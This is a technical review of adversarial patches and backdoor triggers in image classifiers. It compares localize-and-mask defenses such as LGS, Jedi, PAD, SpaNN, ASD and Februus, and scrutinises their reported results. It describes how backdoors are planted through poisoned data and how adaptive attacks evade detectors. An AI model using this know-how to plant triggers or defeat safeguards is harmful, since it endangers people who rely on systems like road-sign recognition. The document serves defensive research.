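# Finding and masking adversarial patches and backdoor triggers: can one defense serve both?

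## How do an adversarial patch and a backdoor trigger differ?

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. It learns to do this from training data, a large collection of correctly labeled pictures. An attacker can make it return a wrong label by changing only a small part of a picture, and researchers have studied two ways of doing this.

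An adversarial patch is a small image region whose pixels an attacker chooses after training to make a model trained without tampering err. A backdoor is behavior planted in a model during training that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A patch trigger is a trigger confined to a small region of the image. The attacker usually wants one particular wrong answer, called the target label.

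An adversarial patch and a backdoor trigger can look identical to an observer. The defenses against them are also similar, and many try to locate the hostile region, cover it and classify the image again. Whether one such defense could handle both attacks depends on how much the attacks share beyond their appearance.

### The same stop sign, attacked twice

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, trained ordinary road-sign classifiers and then computed black and white stickers that would make them label a stop sign as "Speed Limit 45". A passer-by would probably take the stickers for graffiti. The researchers first let an optimizer alter the whole face of the sign, with a penalty that concentrated the changes in a few places, which showed where the classifier was weakest. They then confined the stickers to those places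 and optimized the pattern again, averaging over photographs from different distances and angles and penalizing colors that a printer can't reproduce. On a real sign, the stickers produced the target label in every lab test image and in 84.8% of the video frames shot from a moving car.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, got much the same result with a yellow Post-it note. They added a yellow square to copies of training pictures of stop signs, labeled the copies as speed-limit signs, and trained a network on the copies and the original pictures together. The network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network trained only on the original pictures. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95%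 confidence.

A yellow square is not especially suited to being a backdoor trigger, and pictures of a flower and a bomb worked slightly better. The square had little effect on the network without the backdoor, which correctly labeled 81.3% of stop signs with the square and 87.8% of those without it.

### One formula for both

A single line describes what happens to the picture in either case:

x′ = r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ p

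Here x is the clean image, x′ is the image that the classifier receives, and p is an array holding the attacker's content. The mask r has the same width and height as the image and is 0 inside the attacked region and 1 elsewhere. The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula therefore keeps the original pixels outside the region and replaces those inside it with the attacker's.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses this formula to describe a patch attacker who may put any content into a region of limited size, anywhere on the image. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same equation for stamping a backdoor trigger onto an image, but swaps the roles of 0 and 1 and also allows values in between, which let the original image show through.

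So the formula can't tell the attacks apart. The difference lies in where p comes from and what sort of classifier receives x′. Write F for the classifier, y for the true label, t for the target label, and L for the loss, a number that is small when the classifier's output agrees with a given label. A patch attacker takes F as it is and looks for content:

choose p to minimize L(F(x′), t)

A backdoor attacker settles on p and works on the classifier:

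choose F to minimize L(F(x), y) + L(F(x′), t)

The first term in the second expression keeps the model accurate on clean images, so that nobody notices anything wrong. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) describes this as training one model for two tasks at once, with a weight on each loss to balance them.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, make the patch search useful outside the computer by averaging the loss over many images, positions, sizes and rotations, so that one printed sticker works in scenes the attacker has never seen. In their demonstration, a network labeled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker lay beside the fruit. As a control, they pasted in a photograph of a real toaster, which fooled the networks far less often than the computed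 patches did. Their explanation is that a classifier that must give a single label learns to pick out the most salient item in the frame, and that optimization can produce something more salient than any real object.

### What each attacker must control

A threat model describes what an attacker can see and change. Both differ between adversarial patch attacks and backdoor attacks.

| | Adversarial patch | Patch trigger |
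|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model | An honest party | A malicious trainer, or an honest one using data or code that the attacker altered |
| When the attacker acts | At test time | During training, and again at test time to show the trigger |
| Who knows the region's content | The attacker, who computes it for a finished model; the defender doesn't know it | The attacker, who fixes it in advance; the defender doesn't know it, but the model's weights encode a response to it |
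| Optimized or arbitrary content | Optimized | Usually arbitrary, sometimes optimized |
| On the stop sign | Computed black and white stickers | A yellow Post-it note |

In Gu and colleagues' setting, a user without enough computing power sends a network design and training data to an outside firm and gets trained weights back. The user tests the model's accuracy on a private set of held-out images and rejects it if the accuracy is too low. This test can't catch a backdoor because none of the held-out images contains the trigger. The survey *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) treats this as the more powerful of the two common threat models because the attacker controls all of training.

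Other attackers need less access. Some only add altered pictures to the training data, either with false labels, as in the stop-sign case, or with correct ones. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) calls these dirty-label and clean-label attacks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tampered only with the code that computes the loss, and never saw the data or the finished model. Whether the attacker influenced training at all is therefore a better dividing line than who trained the model.

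*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the standard taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, makes the same distinction. It lists evasion attacks and poisoning attacks under separate headings and places backdoors under poisoning.

The difference in content is less clear. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who can choose any trigger can pick one that people won't notice, whereas the appearance of a sticker computed against a network without a backdoor is determined by the optimization. But attackers may also optimize a trigger, and *Hypnopaedia-Aware Machine Unlearning via Psychometrics of Artificial Mental Imagery* (2024) includes both handcrafted and optimized triggers in its taxonomy. A defender therefore can't assume that the content will look either plain or strange.

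A backdoor trigger can be a patch, but it can also be a faint pattern blended into the whole image or a change that differs from one image to the next. Patch triggers remain important because they survive being photographed. *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense* (2024) argues that stealthier triggers are more fragile when photographed, so patches are the more likely danger in physical settings.

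Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call backdoors a "strictly inferior threat model" because the attacker must change the model, while an adversarial patch achieves the same effect with only access to it. Changing the model mostly lets the attacker use a smaller trigger and choose it more freely. For example, a single pixel sets off the backdoor they planted in a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

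### Where the boundary blurs

Neural Cleanse is a program that inspects a model for backdoors without having seen the trigger. It takes a possible target label t and adjusts both the mask and the content until the altered images receive that label, while keeping the replaced area small. In the notation above, it looks for the r and p that minimize

‖1 − r‖₁ + L(F(x′), t)

where the first term adds up the replaced area, and r may take fractional values so that an optimizer can adjust it gradually. If a small region suffices, Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor.

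Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov observe that such detectors are in effect searching for the smallest adversarial patch. In their view, the papers on these detectors never explained this connection. Any image classifier can be fooled by some patch, so the detector relies on an empirical hunch that patches against clean models are big and triggers are small.

They showed that an attacker can defeat the hunch by training the model to resist the patches that Neural Cleanse finds while also planting a backdoor. Neural Cleanse then recovered a larger region from this model than from a clean one, although the planted trigger still worked on 99.94% of images. Ordinary accuracy dropped by 0.9%.

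Tao and colleagues found that a small patch can act like a backdoor trigger even when no attacker has tampered with the model's training. In VGG16, a publicly available network trained normally on ImageNet, a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels on a 224 × 224 image made the network assign one target label to 93.82% of the validation images. The patch covered 0.9% of the image, while the planted trigger they compared it with, in another model, covered 4.6%.

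They call such weaknesses natural backdoors. They define a model as having one if it is accurate on clean inputs but some fixed transformation moves most inputs of a class to the target label without changing what a person would see in them. The definition does not depend on who caused the weakness. They found 315 natural backdoors of various kinds across 56 normally trained models, some of them language models, while existing scanners found at most 65. They attribute these backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data.

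A natural patch backdoor closely resembles a small adversarial patch. Tao and colleagues distinguish natural backdoors from universal adversarial perturbations, which are changes too faint to see that disturb a model on nearly any image and have no set target. That contrast doesn't help much here, because the patch of Brown and colleagues is plainly visible, works on nearly any image and does have a target. Tao and colleagues also assume an attacker with access to a clean trained model and a few sample inputs, which is a patch attacker by the table above. The two papers do differ in emphasis, since the simplest trigger in Tao and colleagues' work sits at a fixed place, while Brown and colleagues trained their patch to work anywhere. This report uses "backdoor" for something planted, so it counts a natural backdoor as a vulnerability to adversarial patches that behaves like a backdoor. Natural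 backdoors are also an obvious test for a patch defense such as PatchCleanser.

*PatchBackdoor* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2023) uses an optimized patch to give an unmodified model the dormant behavior of a backdoor. The attacker fixes the patch permanently in the camera's view, such as on a wall or a car hood. The patch is meant to do nothing until a second object, chosen by the attacker, appears. It is optimized with two losses, one that keeps the model's answers unchanged when the patch appears alone and one that rewards the target label when the patch and trigger object appear together. Setting the weight on the first loss to zero produces a standard adversarial patch.

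The attack succeeded on 93% to 99% of images across three network types and three datasets. Clean accuracy fell by roughly 10 to 15 points on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 × 32 images, and by less on larger images. The patch on the CIFAR-10 images was a sidebar seven pixels wide, over a fifth of their width. In a physical test with a printed sheet below traffic signs and a model car as the trigger, clean accuracy was 90.73% and the attack success rate was 100% on the researchers' own photographs.

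Yuan and colleagues also claim that defenses against adversarial patches don't apply, because those defenses look for a patch that changes the prediction and their patch usually doesn't change it. They didn't test this claim on any patch defense. The argument seems hasty, because the patch does change the prediction once the trigger object is in view, and covering the patch would leave an untampered model with an image of an ordinary object.

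An attacker can also run an ordinary search for adversarial content against a model that contains a planted backdoor. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) reports that such searches readily find alternative triggers. An attack's success alone doesn't show whether the new content works through the planted behavior or through an unrelated weakness.

### Find, cover, classify again

A localize-and-mask defense estimates where the patch or trigger is, covers that area, and runs the classifier on the result. Some defenses look for the area in the pixels themselves. Others use a saliency map, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to the model's prediction, and treat a small area with outsized influence as suspect. The defense covers the area with a plain color or by inpainting, which fills it with plausible content inferred from the rest of the image. PatchCleanser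 instead tries masks all over the image, without estimating the location.

If the mask covers every pixel the attacker added, it no longer matters for that image how the attacker chose them. But the computed stickers target a clean model, while the Post-it relies on a backdoor that remains in the model when the next image arrives. In both cases, the model has to classify a partly hidden stop sign, and a mask over the lettering removes evidence it needs.

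Several measures describe how well a defense works. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the classifier labels correctly with the defense running. Recovered accuracy is the share of attacked images that receive their true label with the defense running. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images that receive the attacker's target label. The last two need not add up to 100%, because an attacked image can receive a label that is neither the true one nor the target. Suppose that 100 stop signs carry a sticker designed to make the classifier label them "speed limit", and that the defended classifier labels 70 of them "stop", 10 "speed limit" and 20 "yield". The attack success rate is only 10%, but recovered accuracy is 70%, because the classifier still mislabels 30 signs.

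Papers don't always define attack success the same way. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the model predicting the attacker's target label, as this report does. Yuan and colleagues count any misclassified image that contains the trigger as a success.

Certified robust accuracy is the share of labeled test images for which the answer is provably correct under every attack in a stated set, such as every possible content of a square patch of a given size at every position. It covers even the attacks in that set that nobody has thought of yet, whereas recovered accuracy depends on which attacks the experimenters tried. Checking a certificate requires the true label, so Xiang and colleagues present certified robust accuracy as an estimate of robustness in use, not as a guarantee for each new image.

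All these numbers depend on what the attacker knew. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's weights and compute with them, while one with black-box access has to rely on the model's answers or on similar models. Brown and colleagues tested a black-box attack by optimizing a patch on four networks and trying it on a fifth. Eykholt and colleagues assumed white-box access, partly because an attacker might reverse-engineer a vehicle's model and partly because defenses should be tested against strong attackers. In an adaptive attack, the attacker has full knowledge of both the model and the defense, and can design the sticker to evade detection.

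Defenders can also be white-box or black-box. Abbasi and colleagues call a defender white-box if it has the model's internals or training data, and black-box if it can only send the model queries. Computing a saliency map from a network's gradients requires access to its internals. Covering parts of the picture and comparing the model's answers requires only queries, and a filter that works on the pixels alone can search for a patch or trigger before the picture reaches the model.

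## How can a patch be found from the pixels alone?

An attacker makes an adversarial patch by searching for pixels that fool the classifier, whether or not they resemble anything in a photograph. The result is often a square of clashing colors that change sharply from one pixel to the next. A program can look for such squares without running the classifier, so it works with any existing model and requires no retraining.

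A patch looks odd only as a by-product of the search that produced it, so an attacker who knows which oddity the program measures can search for a patch without it. Most of the disagreement about these defenses is over how much harm such a patch can still do. None of these defenses has a certificate that limits the harm, so researchers have to test for it, and their tests have often been too easy.

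### Dimming the sharp changes

Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, proposed one of the first defenses of this kind, usually shortened to LGS. For the pixel at horizontal position a and vertical position b, LGS computes the size of the image gradient:

‖∇x(a, b)‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²)

In a digital image, the two derivatives are differences between neighboring pixels. The image gradient is zero in a clear sky and large along a hard edge. It is separate from the loss gradient that attackers use, which describes how the classifier's error changes when a pixel changes.

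LGS then rescales the values so that the smallest in the image becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

g(x) = (‖∇x‖ − ‖∇x‖min) / (‖∇x‖max − ‖∇x‖min)

Dimming the whole image in proportion to g would weaken a patch, but it would also damage the outline of every object. LGS therefore divides g into blocks of 15 × 15 pixels that overlap by 5 pixels, and averages g within each block. If the average exceeds 0.1, the block keeps its values. Otherwise LGS sets them all to 0. A vertical edge one pixel wide crosses only 15 of a block's 225 pixels, so even at full strength it produces an average of 0.07 and the block is not dimmed. Noise raises g at most of the 225 pixels, which can push the average above 0.1.

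The last step dims the pixels in the remaining blocks. Writing ḡ for the filtered map, LGS passes this image to the classifier:

T(x) = x ⊙ (1 − λḡ(x))

λ sets the strength of the darkening, and LGS clips λḡ to between 0 and 1. At λ = 2.3, the setting that Naseer and colleagues used most, any pixel in a flagged block with g above about 0.43 turns black, while a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness. Despite its name, LGS darkens pixels rather than averaging them with their neighbors. It also doesn't produce a mask with a definite border.

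Naseer and colleagues tested LGS with the Inception v3 network on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. The attack, LaVAN, computes a new square of noise for every image. They placed each square near the border, where it was least likely to cover the main object. The table gives the percentage of images that the network labeled correctly.

| | No attack | 42 × 42 square (2% of image) | 52 × 52 (3%) | 60 × 60 (4%) |
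|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 75.61 | 11.00 | 2.79 | 0.78 |
| LGS, λ = 1.5 | 72.72 | 67.68 | 64.13 | 55.67 |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.05 | 70.90 | 69.84 | 69.37 |
| Median filter | 70.59 | 63.90 | 62.15 | 59.81 |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 70.04 | 45.00 | 33.72 | 22.04 |

At the stronger setting, the size of the square made little difference. Clean accuracy fell by 4.6 points, because some harmless parts of ordinary photographs also have sharp texture. General-purpose filters that reduced clean accuracy by a similar amount recovered less. The border placement probably helped LGS, since darkening a corner hides little of the object.

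In a second test, Naseer and colleagues used the toaster patch of Brown and colleagues at 95 × 95 pixels, about a tenth of the image. LGS raised accuracy from 0% to 90.5% on 1,000 attacked images. That is well above the network's accuracy on clean images, which suggests that these images were easy to classify. They were chosen carefully, because a patch of that size at a random position would often have covered the object.

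### An attack that takes LGS into account

In those experiments the attacker ignored the defense, whereas an adaptive attacker optimizes the patch with the defense included. The usual search computes how a small change to each patch pixel would affect the loss, then adjusts the pixels accordingly. With LGS in place, that calculation must also run backward through LGS, but a step such as "set the block to 0 unless its average exceeds 0.1" has no useful derivative.

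Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) gets around such steps. The attacker runs the defense normally in the forward pass but, when computing gradients, replaces it with a simple function, usually one that leaves the image unchanged.

Naseer and colleagues ran BPDA on 1,000 ImageNet images with 42 × 42 squares. The attack success rate was 88% without a defense, 75% with the median filter, 73.3% with JPEG compression and 18% with LGS. They argued that BPDA is less effective against LGS because LGS pushes the noisy pixels close to zero.

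Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, came to the opposite conclusion. LGS held up against an ordinary attack in their tests, with accuracy of 78%, 75% and 71% for the three sizes of square. When they let the attack compute its derivatives through the dimming step, accuracy fell to 14%, 5% and 3%, even though the attacker could place the square only in a corner of the image. The block and threshold steps still had no derivative, but the attack needed only the derivative of the multiplication.

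The formula suggests why the two tests disagree. Changing a pixel of x alters T(x) by changing both the pixel's own brightness and g, which depends on the difference between that pixel and its neighbors. BPDA keeps only the first effect, so it doesn't show the attacker that a smoother pattern would escape the dimming. The attack by Chiang and colleagues does. The first test's result therefore seems to reflect the crude approximation more than the robustness of LGS. The two papers also score attacks differently, since Naseer and colleagues required a chosen target label and Chiang and colleagues accepted any wrong label, but that can't explain an accuracy of 3%.

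### Measuring disorder

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, replaced the gradient with Shannon entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a set of values is. For a small window of an image, it is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the window's pixels that have the value i, and the sum runs over all values that occur.

If the 64 pixels in an 8 × 8 window all have different values, each pᵢ is 1/64, and the entropy is −64 × (1/64) × log₂(1/64) = 6 bits. If they all have the same value, as in the middle of a yellow Post-it, the only pᵢ is 1 and the entropy is 0. A window that is half black and half white has an entropy of 1 bit.

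The entropy formula doesn't depend on where the pixels are. A black and white checkerboard has the sharpest possible gradients but only 1 bit of entropy, while a smooth ramp through 64 shades of gray has weak gradients and 6 bits. So an attacker who can evade LGS can't necessarily evade Jedi.

Before building the defense, Tarchoun and colleagues compared 50 × 50 pixel samples from ordinary photographs and adversarial patches. The patches had at least 30% higher entropy on average, although the two ranges overlapped slightly. They also tracked a patch's entropy as the optimizer turned it from a uniform square into a finished patch. The entropy soon passed the average for natural images and ended close to that of random noise. The researchers suggest that a patch has to pack a lot of information into a small area to outweigh everything else in the scene.

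Jedi slides a window across the image, computes the entropy at each position, and so builds a heat map. It keeps only the positions above a threshold:

threshold = μ + (w₁ + w₂)σ

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of entropy in a set of clean images. The user sets w₁ according to how much risk is acceptable, and w₂ adjusts the threshold to the entropy of the current image, because a threshold that suits an empty corridor wouldn't suit a forest. If clean windows averaged 5 bits with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the weights added up to 2, Jedi would keep windows above 6 bits.

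The remaining map usually contains a few fragments of the patch and some stray spots elsewhere. The stray spots mostly come from edges of real objects and tend to be scattered, so Jedi deletes scattered clusters. It then turns the fragments into a solid mask using an autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild a complete pattern from an incomplete one. The autoencoder is small, with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, and Tarchoun and colleagues trained it on simulated masks that showed likely positions, sizes and shapes of patches.

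The final step is inpainting. Jedi works inward from the edge of the mask, replacing each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels outside the mask, with weights that follow the direction of the surrounding lines. The repair needn't reproduce what the patch covered, as long as the classifier can label the image correctly.

### How well Jedi worked in its own tests

Tarchoun and colleagues counted a patch as detected if the overlap between Jedi's mask and the real patch was more than half of the total area they covered. By this standard, Jedi detected 87.2% of LaVAN squares on ImageNet and 90.7% of the patches of Brown and colleagues on Pascal VOC, another photograph collection. LGS detected 44.5% and 34.3%, but it dims scattered pixels, so it will always do poorly on a test of solid masks. Jedi detected 93.5% of the patches in CASIA, a set of indoor pictures of people.

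On INRIA, a set of busier outdoor pictures of people, Jedi detected only 38.8% of patches, while LGS detected 73.1%. The paper's headline average of 90% detection matches the mean of its three better results, but including INRIA lowers the mean to about 78%. *Jedi* also leaves out INRIA when it claims in its conclusion to accurately localize 85.3% to 93.5% of patches. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the 90% figure without mentioning the exception.

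The other headline figure is a recovery rate of up to 94%, meaning the share of successful attacks that the defense reverses. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 classifier, the recovery rate was 67%. The classifier labeled 74.1% of images correctly before the attack, 39.3% under attack, and 64.3% under attack with Jedi running, which is the recovered accuracy as this report defines it. Jedi also caused errors on 2.8% of the images that the classifier had still labeled correctly under attack.

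Tarchoun and colleagues also ran PatchCleanser on the same benchmark. With a 6 × 6 grid of masks, it reached 64.0% and took about ten times as long as Jedi.

### Can a patch have low entropy and still work?

An attacker could try to get around Jedi with a patch that looks like a real object. Such patches can be made with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic pictures. Tarchoun and colleagues tried them only on object detectors, which find objects in an image and draw boxes around them, because the patches fooled image classifiers at most 8% of the time.

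They report that Jedi did about as well on natural-looking patches as on ordinary ones, with a recovery rate of up to 76%, and that LGS did much worse. They conclude that adversarial patches may need high entropy even when they look natural. But their localization table lists the poor INRIA result as a test on natural-looking patches, and in that test LGS found nearly twice as many patches as Jedi. The attack also wasn't truly adaptive, because its designers wanted patches that people would overlook and had no reason to keep the entropy low.

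Tarchoun and colleagues built an attack that keeps a patch's entropy under a fixed limit. Entropy has no derivative that an optimizer could follow, so they ran the usual search and interrupted it at intervals. If the patch was over the limit, a second routine picked some of its colors at random, tried replacing each with the closest color already in the patch, and kept whichever version still fooled the model most often. It repeated this until the patch was under the limit, and then the main search resumed. They tried limits of 7 and 5 bits on Pascal VOC.

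Low-entropy patches partly evaded Jedi, but lowering the entropy also cut the attack's success rate against the undefended model from 64% to as little as 8%. Tarchoun and colleagues therefore argue that an attacker can evade Jedi only by making the patch much less effective. They add that this conclusion rests on experiments and that proving it would take further work in information theory.

The experiment shows that one search method failed. Merging colors at random is an inefficient way to lower entropy, and the optimizer had no gradient to guide the merging. LGS also seemed safe until attackers used a better derivative.

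The stop-sign stickers of Eykholt and colleagues are another reason for doubt. They fooled the classifier even though they were black and white, and so had at most 1 bit of entropy as designed. Shading and blur would raise the entropy in a photograph. Eykholt and colleagues computed the stickers for one sign, which is easier than making a universal patch that has to work in any scene, but an attacker targeting one stop sign doesn't need a universal patch.

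### Other clues, and a second look at the old ones

Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, looked for properties that a patch would have whatever it looked like. One is that a patch has little to do with its surroundings. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one region reduces uncertainty about its neighbor:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A|B) is the entropy that remains in region A once region B is known. Neighboring regions of leaves each have high entropy, but knowing one helps predict the other, so a forest should cause fewer false alarms than it does with entropy alone.

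The second property is image quality. An attacker who pastes a patch into a file usually takes it from a source with a different compression history. PAD compresses the image again at several quality settings and compares the results with the original, which makes regions of different quality stand out. It then adds the heat maps for the two properties with equal weight. To get clear outlines of the hot areas, PAD uses Segment Anything, a general-purpose program that outlines every object in a picture, and then paints the outlined areas black. No part of PAD needs training on patches.

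Jing and colleagues tested PAD on object detectors with the INRIA photographs. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. Faster R-CNN scored 96.1 without an attack and an average of 65.2 under six natural-looking patches. LGS raised that average to 70.4, Jedi to 67.5 and PAD to 83.5. Jedi's gain of about 2 points is hard to reconcile with Tarchoun and colleagues' claim that it resists natural-looking patches. On YOLOv3, another detector, Jedi lowered the score under one printable patch from 78.8 to 59.8.

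The two older defenses, LGS and Jedi, still did well against squares of plain noise. A 100 × 100 pixel square cut Faster R-CNN's score to 3.8, and LGS restored it to 96.1 and Jedi to 94.2. But a good score alone doesn't prove that a defense found the patch. For a slightly smaller square, Jedi's masks covered at least half of the patch only 9.4% of the time, yet the score recovered to 94.2. Either a partial mask was enough or something else was disabling the patch. In a separate test on photographs of printed patches, Jing and colleagues concluded that Jedi missed the patches and that the attack weakened because Jedi resizes the image for its autoencoder.

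Jing and colleagues note that PAD has a smaller difference in image quality to detect when the attacker prints the patch, because the camera then records the patch and the scene together. They tested PAD on existing kinds of patch, not on patches optimized to evade it.

### Many thresholds in place of one

LGS and Jedi each depend on a threshold, and an attacker who knows its value can design a patch that stays just below it. *SpaNN* (Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) uses twenty thresholds instead of one. It works from the output of the classifier's first layer, not from the pixels alone, but that layer responds mostly to simple local patterns, and SpaNN treats its output much as Jedi treats its entropy map.

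SpaNN applies a series of thresholds, from 0% to 95% of the strongest neuron response in the image. At each threshold, it keeps the neurons with stronger responses, groups adjacent ones into clusters, and records the number of neurons, the number of clusters, and how spread out the clusters are. As the threshold rises, these measurements change differently in clean and attacked images, and a small network learns to tell the two kinds of curve apart. SpaNN detects attacks but doesn't repair the image.

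Byrd Victorica and colleagues compared it with a version of Jedi that flags an image whenever masking changes the classifier's output. The test used ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 classifier, and 32 × 32 pixel patches that had fooled it. The figures are the percentage of clean and attacked images that each method identified correctly.

| | One patch | Two patches | Four patches |
|---|---|---|---|
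| SpaNN | 96.7 | 96.6 | 97.3 |
| Jedi | 89.1 | 83.0 | 80.0 |

SpaNN was trained only on single patches. Another detector, Themis, scored 97.7% on one patch, slightly better than SpaNN, but fell to 63.9% on two because it assumes there is at most one patch. Jedi doesn't make this assumption, but its autoencoder was trained on simulated masks, which several patches at once may not resemble.

Byrd Victorica and colleagues also attacked their own method, this time on an object detector. They added SpaNN's alarm score to the patch's training loss, with a weight that set the priority of avoiding detection. As they raised the weight, the patches lost their effect on the object detector faster than they became undetectable to SpaNN. Tarchoun and colleagues found a similar result for entropy, but here the optimizer had a usable signal to follow.

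They then tested the other defenses on the same patches. Jedi's detection rate dropped well below what its paper had reported for adaptive attacks, although nobody had optimized these patches against Jedi. Some of the patches it missed were weak, so Jedi would not necessarily have failed against all of them in practice. Still, the result suggests that the color-merging attack was not the strongest available.

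### The 2026 comparison

The most direct recent test of LGS and Jedi against informed attackers comes from Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*. Their own defense, ASD, extends the idea behind LGS to several scales. It uses the Haar wavelet, which takes two neighboring values u and v and computes

(u + v)/√2 and (v − u)/√2

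The second value is large where the image changes sharply, much like the gradient in LGS. The first value is a local average, apart from a constant factor. Applying the same step to these averages compares areas twice as wide, and each repetition finds coarser patterns. ASD does this three times in both directions of the image, marks every place where the differences are too large at any scale, and blurs the marked places.

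Zhang and colleagues paired every defense with the same adversarially trained Faster R-CNN. Adversarial training means training a model on attacked images so that it learns to answer them correctly. Here the attacks were faint changes to the whole image, not patches. The table shows average precision on INRIA. AdvPatch is a flat patch on each person, and AdvTshirt covers a larger area and imitates a pattern on cloth.

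| Added to the trained detector | No attack | AdvPatch | AdvTshirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.0 | 55.5 | 9.6 |
| LGS | 95.0 | 63.3 | 35.4 |
| Jedi | 91.2 | 72.0 | 30.2 |
| ASD | 96.1 | 88.0 | 62.0 |

LGS and Jedi both helped, but neither came close to restoring the original score. On a second detector, FCOS, Jedi averaged 21.6 over four patch and clothing attacks, compared with 21.5 for the trained detector alone. LGS averaged 30.7 and ASD 56.2.

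Jedi also lowered performance by nearly 5 points when there was no attack. Jing and colleagues had measured almost no loss on the same photographs, but they used a detector without adversarial training and adjusted Jedi's settings for some patches. How often Jedi masks something harmless evidently depends a lot on the setup.

The comparison may still make Jedi look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues attacked LGS by computing derivatives through the defense, as Chiang and colleagues had done. For Jedi they fell back on assuming that the defense leaves the image unchanged, the same approximation that had made LGS look so strong in 2018. A more accurate derivative might lower Jedi's scores further. The LGS results have a different limitation, because Zhang and colleagues found no official code and wrote their own version.

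They put the most effort into attacking ASD. In one attack, they restricted the patch to a band of brightness around mid-gray that was too narrow for ASD's threshold to flag. Without adversarial training, the detector's score fell to 58.8 even with ASD running. With adversarial training, it stayed at 92.7, and the most damaging of three adaptive attacks lowered it to 88.0. So a low-contrast patch can get past the filter and still do damage, and the good result depends on adversarial training, which changes the model. The filter was supposed to make such a change unnecessary.

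The low-contrast patch is also relevant to Tarchoun and colleagues' view that an effective patch needs high entropy. The band covers 17% of the brightness range, or about 44 of the usual 256 levels, so the patch's brightness entropy can't exceed about 5.5 bits, well below the 8 bits possible with 256 levels. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the patch against Jedi, so it's unknown whether Jedi would detect it.

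Their argument for combining the two defenses has a gap. They reason that an attacker who keeps the wavelet differences small must also keep the pixel changes small, and that adversarial training covers small changes. But their bound shows only the converse, that small pixel changes produce small wavelet differences. A square of one solid color has no differences in its interior, yet it can change every pixel underneath it by a large amount.

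## How is a trigger found from the model's own behavior?

A pixel filter has little to detect in a yellow Post-it on a sign, because the Post-it's interior has zero entropy and its only sharp changes are along its edges. But a backdoored network responds to the Post-it very differently from the rest of the sign. A trigger that works on any image has to outweigh everything else in the picture, so a small and otherwise unimportant area decides the label. A defender can look for that area by examining the network's internal calculations, or by covering parts of the image and checking whether the label changes.

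### Reading the network's gradients

Grad-CAM is a common method for computing a saliency map. It works from the network's last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of coarse grids known as feature maps. Each feature map has high values where the layer detects one kind of visual pattern. Write aᵢ(k, l) for the value of feature map i at row k and column l, and yᶜ for the network's raw score for label c. Grad-CAM first gives each feature map a weight:

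αᵢ = (1/Z) Σₖ Σₗ ∂yᶜ/∂aᵢ(k, l)

Z is the number of positions in the grid, so αᵢ is the average effect on the score of a small increase in that feature map. Grad-CAM then adds up the weighted maps:

M(k, l) = max(0, Σᵢ αᵢ aᵢ(k, l))

Taking the maximum with 0 discards areas that count against the label. The last step rescales M to the range 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the image.

Suppose that a network has only two feature maps, one for red edges and one for yellow squares, and that their weights for "speed limit" are −0.1 and 0.5. On the lettering of a stop sign, the maps' values are 2 and 0, so the weighted sum is −0.2 and M is 0. On the Post-it, the values are 0 and 3, so M is 1.5. The saliency map shows a single bright spot on the Post-it.

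*BadNets*-style triggers produce such spots. *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* (2024) applied Grad-CAM to networks that detect forged faces. When the network had a *BadNets*-style backdoor, the bright area was in the lower right corner of the picture, outside the face.

### Februus

*Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) uses this clue to repair images. It takes the idea of using Grad-CAM from SentiNet, an earlier program that detects hostile regions but does not restore what lies under them. Februus computes the saliency map for the network's predicted label and covers every area above a threshold with a neutral color. A generative adversarial network, trained on unlabeled pictures with random gray boxes, then fills the gap. Without this inpainting, accuracy fell by as much as 10%. The defender sets the threshold beforehand to remove as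 much of each image as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on clean test images below 2%.

The tests covered small photographs, German and Belgian traffic signs, and faces. The triggers included a flower, a Post-it, flag pins and a facial tattoo, and each worked on 100% of images when no defense was used. Februus lowered the attack success rate to 0.25% or less. It restored accuracy to between 90.1% and 97.0%, within half a point of a clean model's accuracy on clean images. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 1.7 points.

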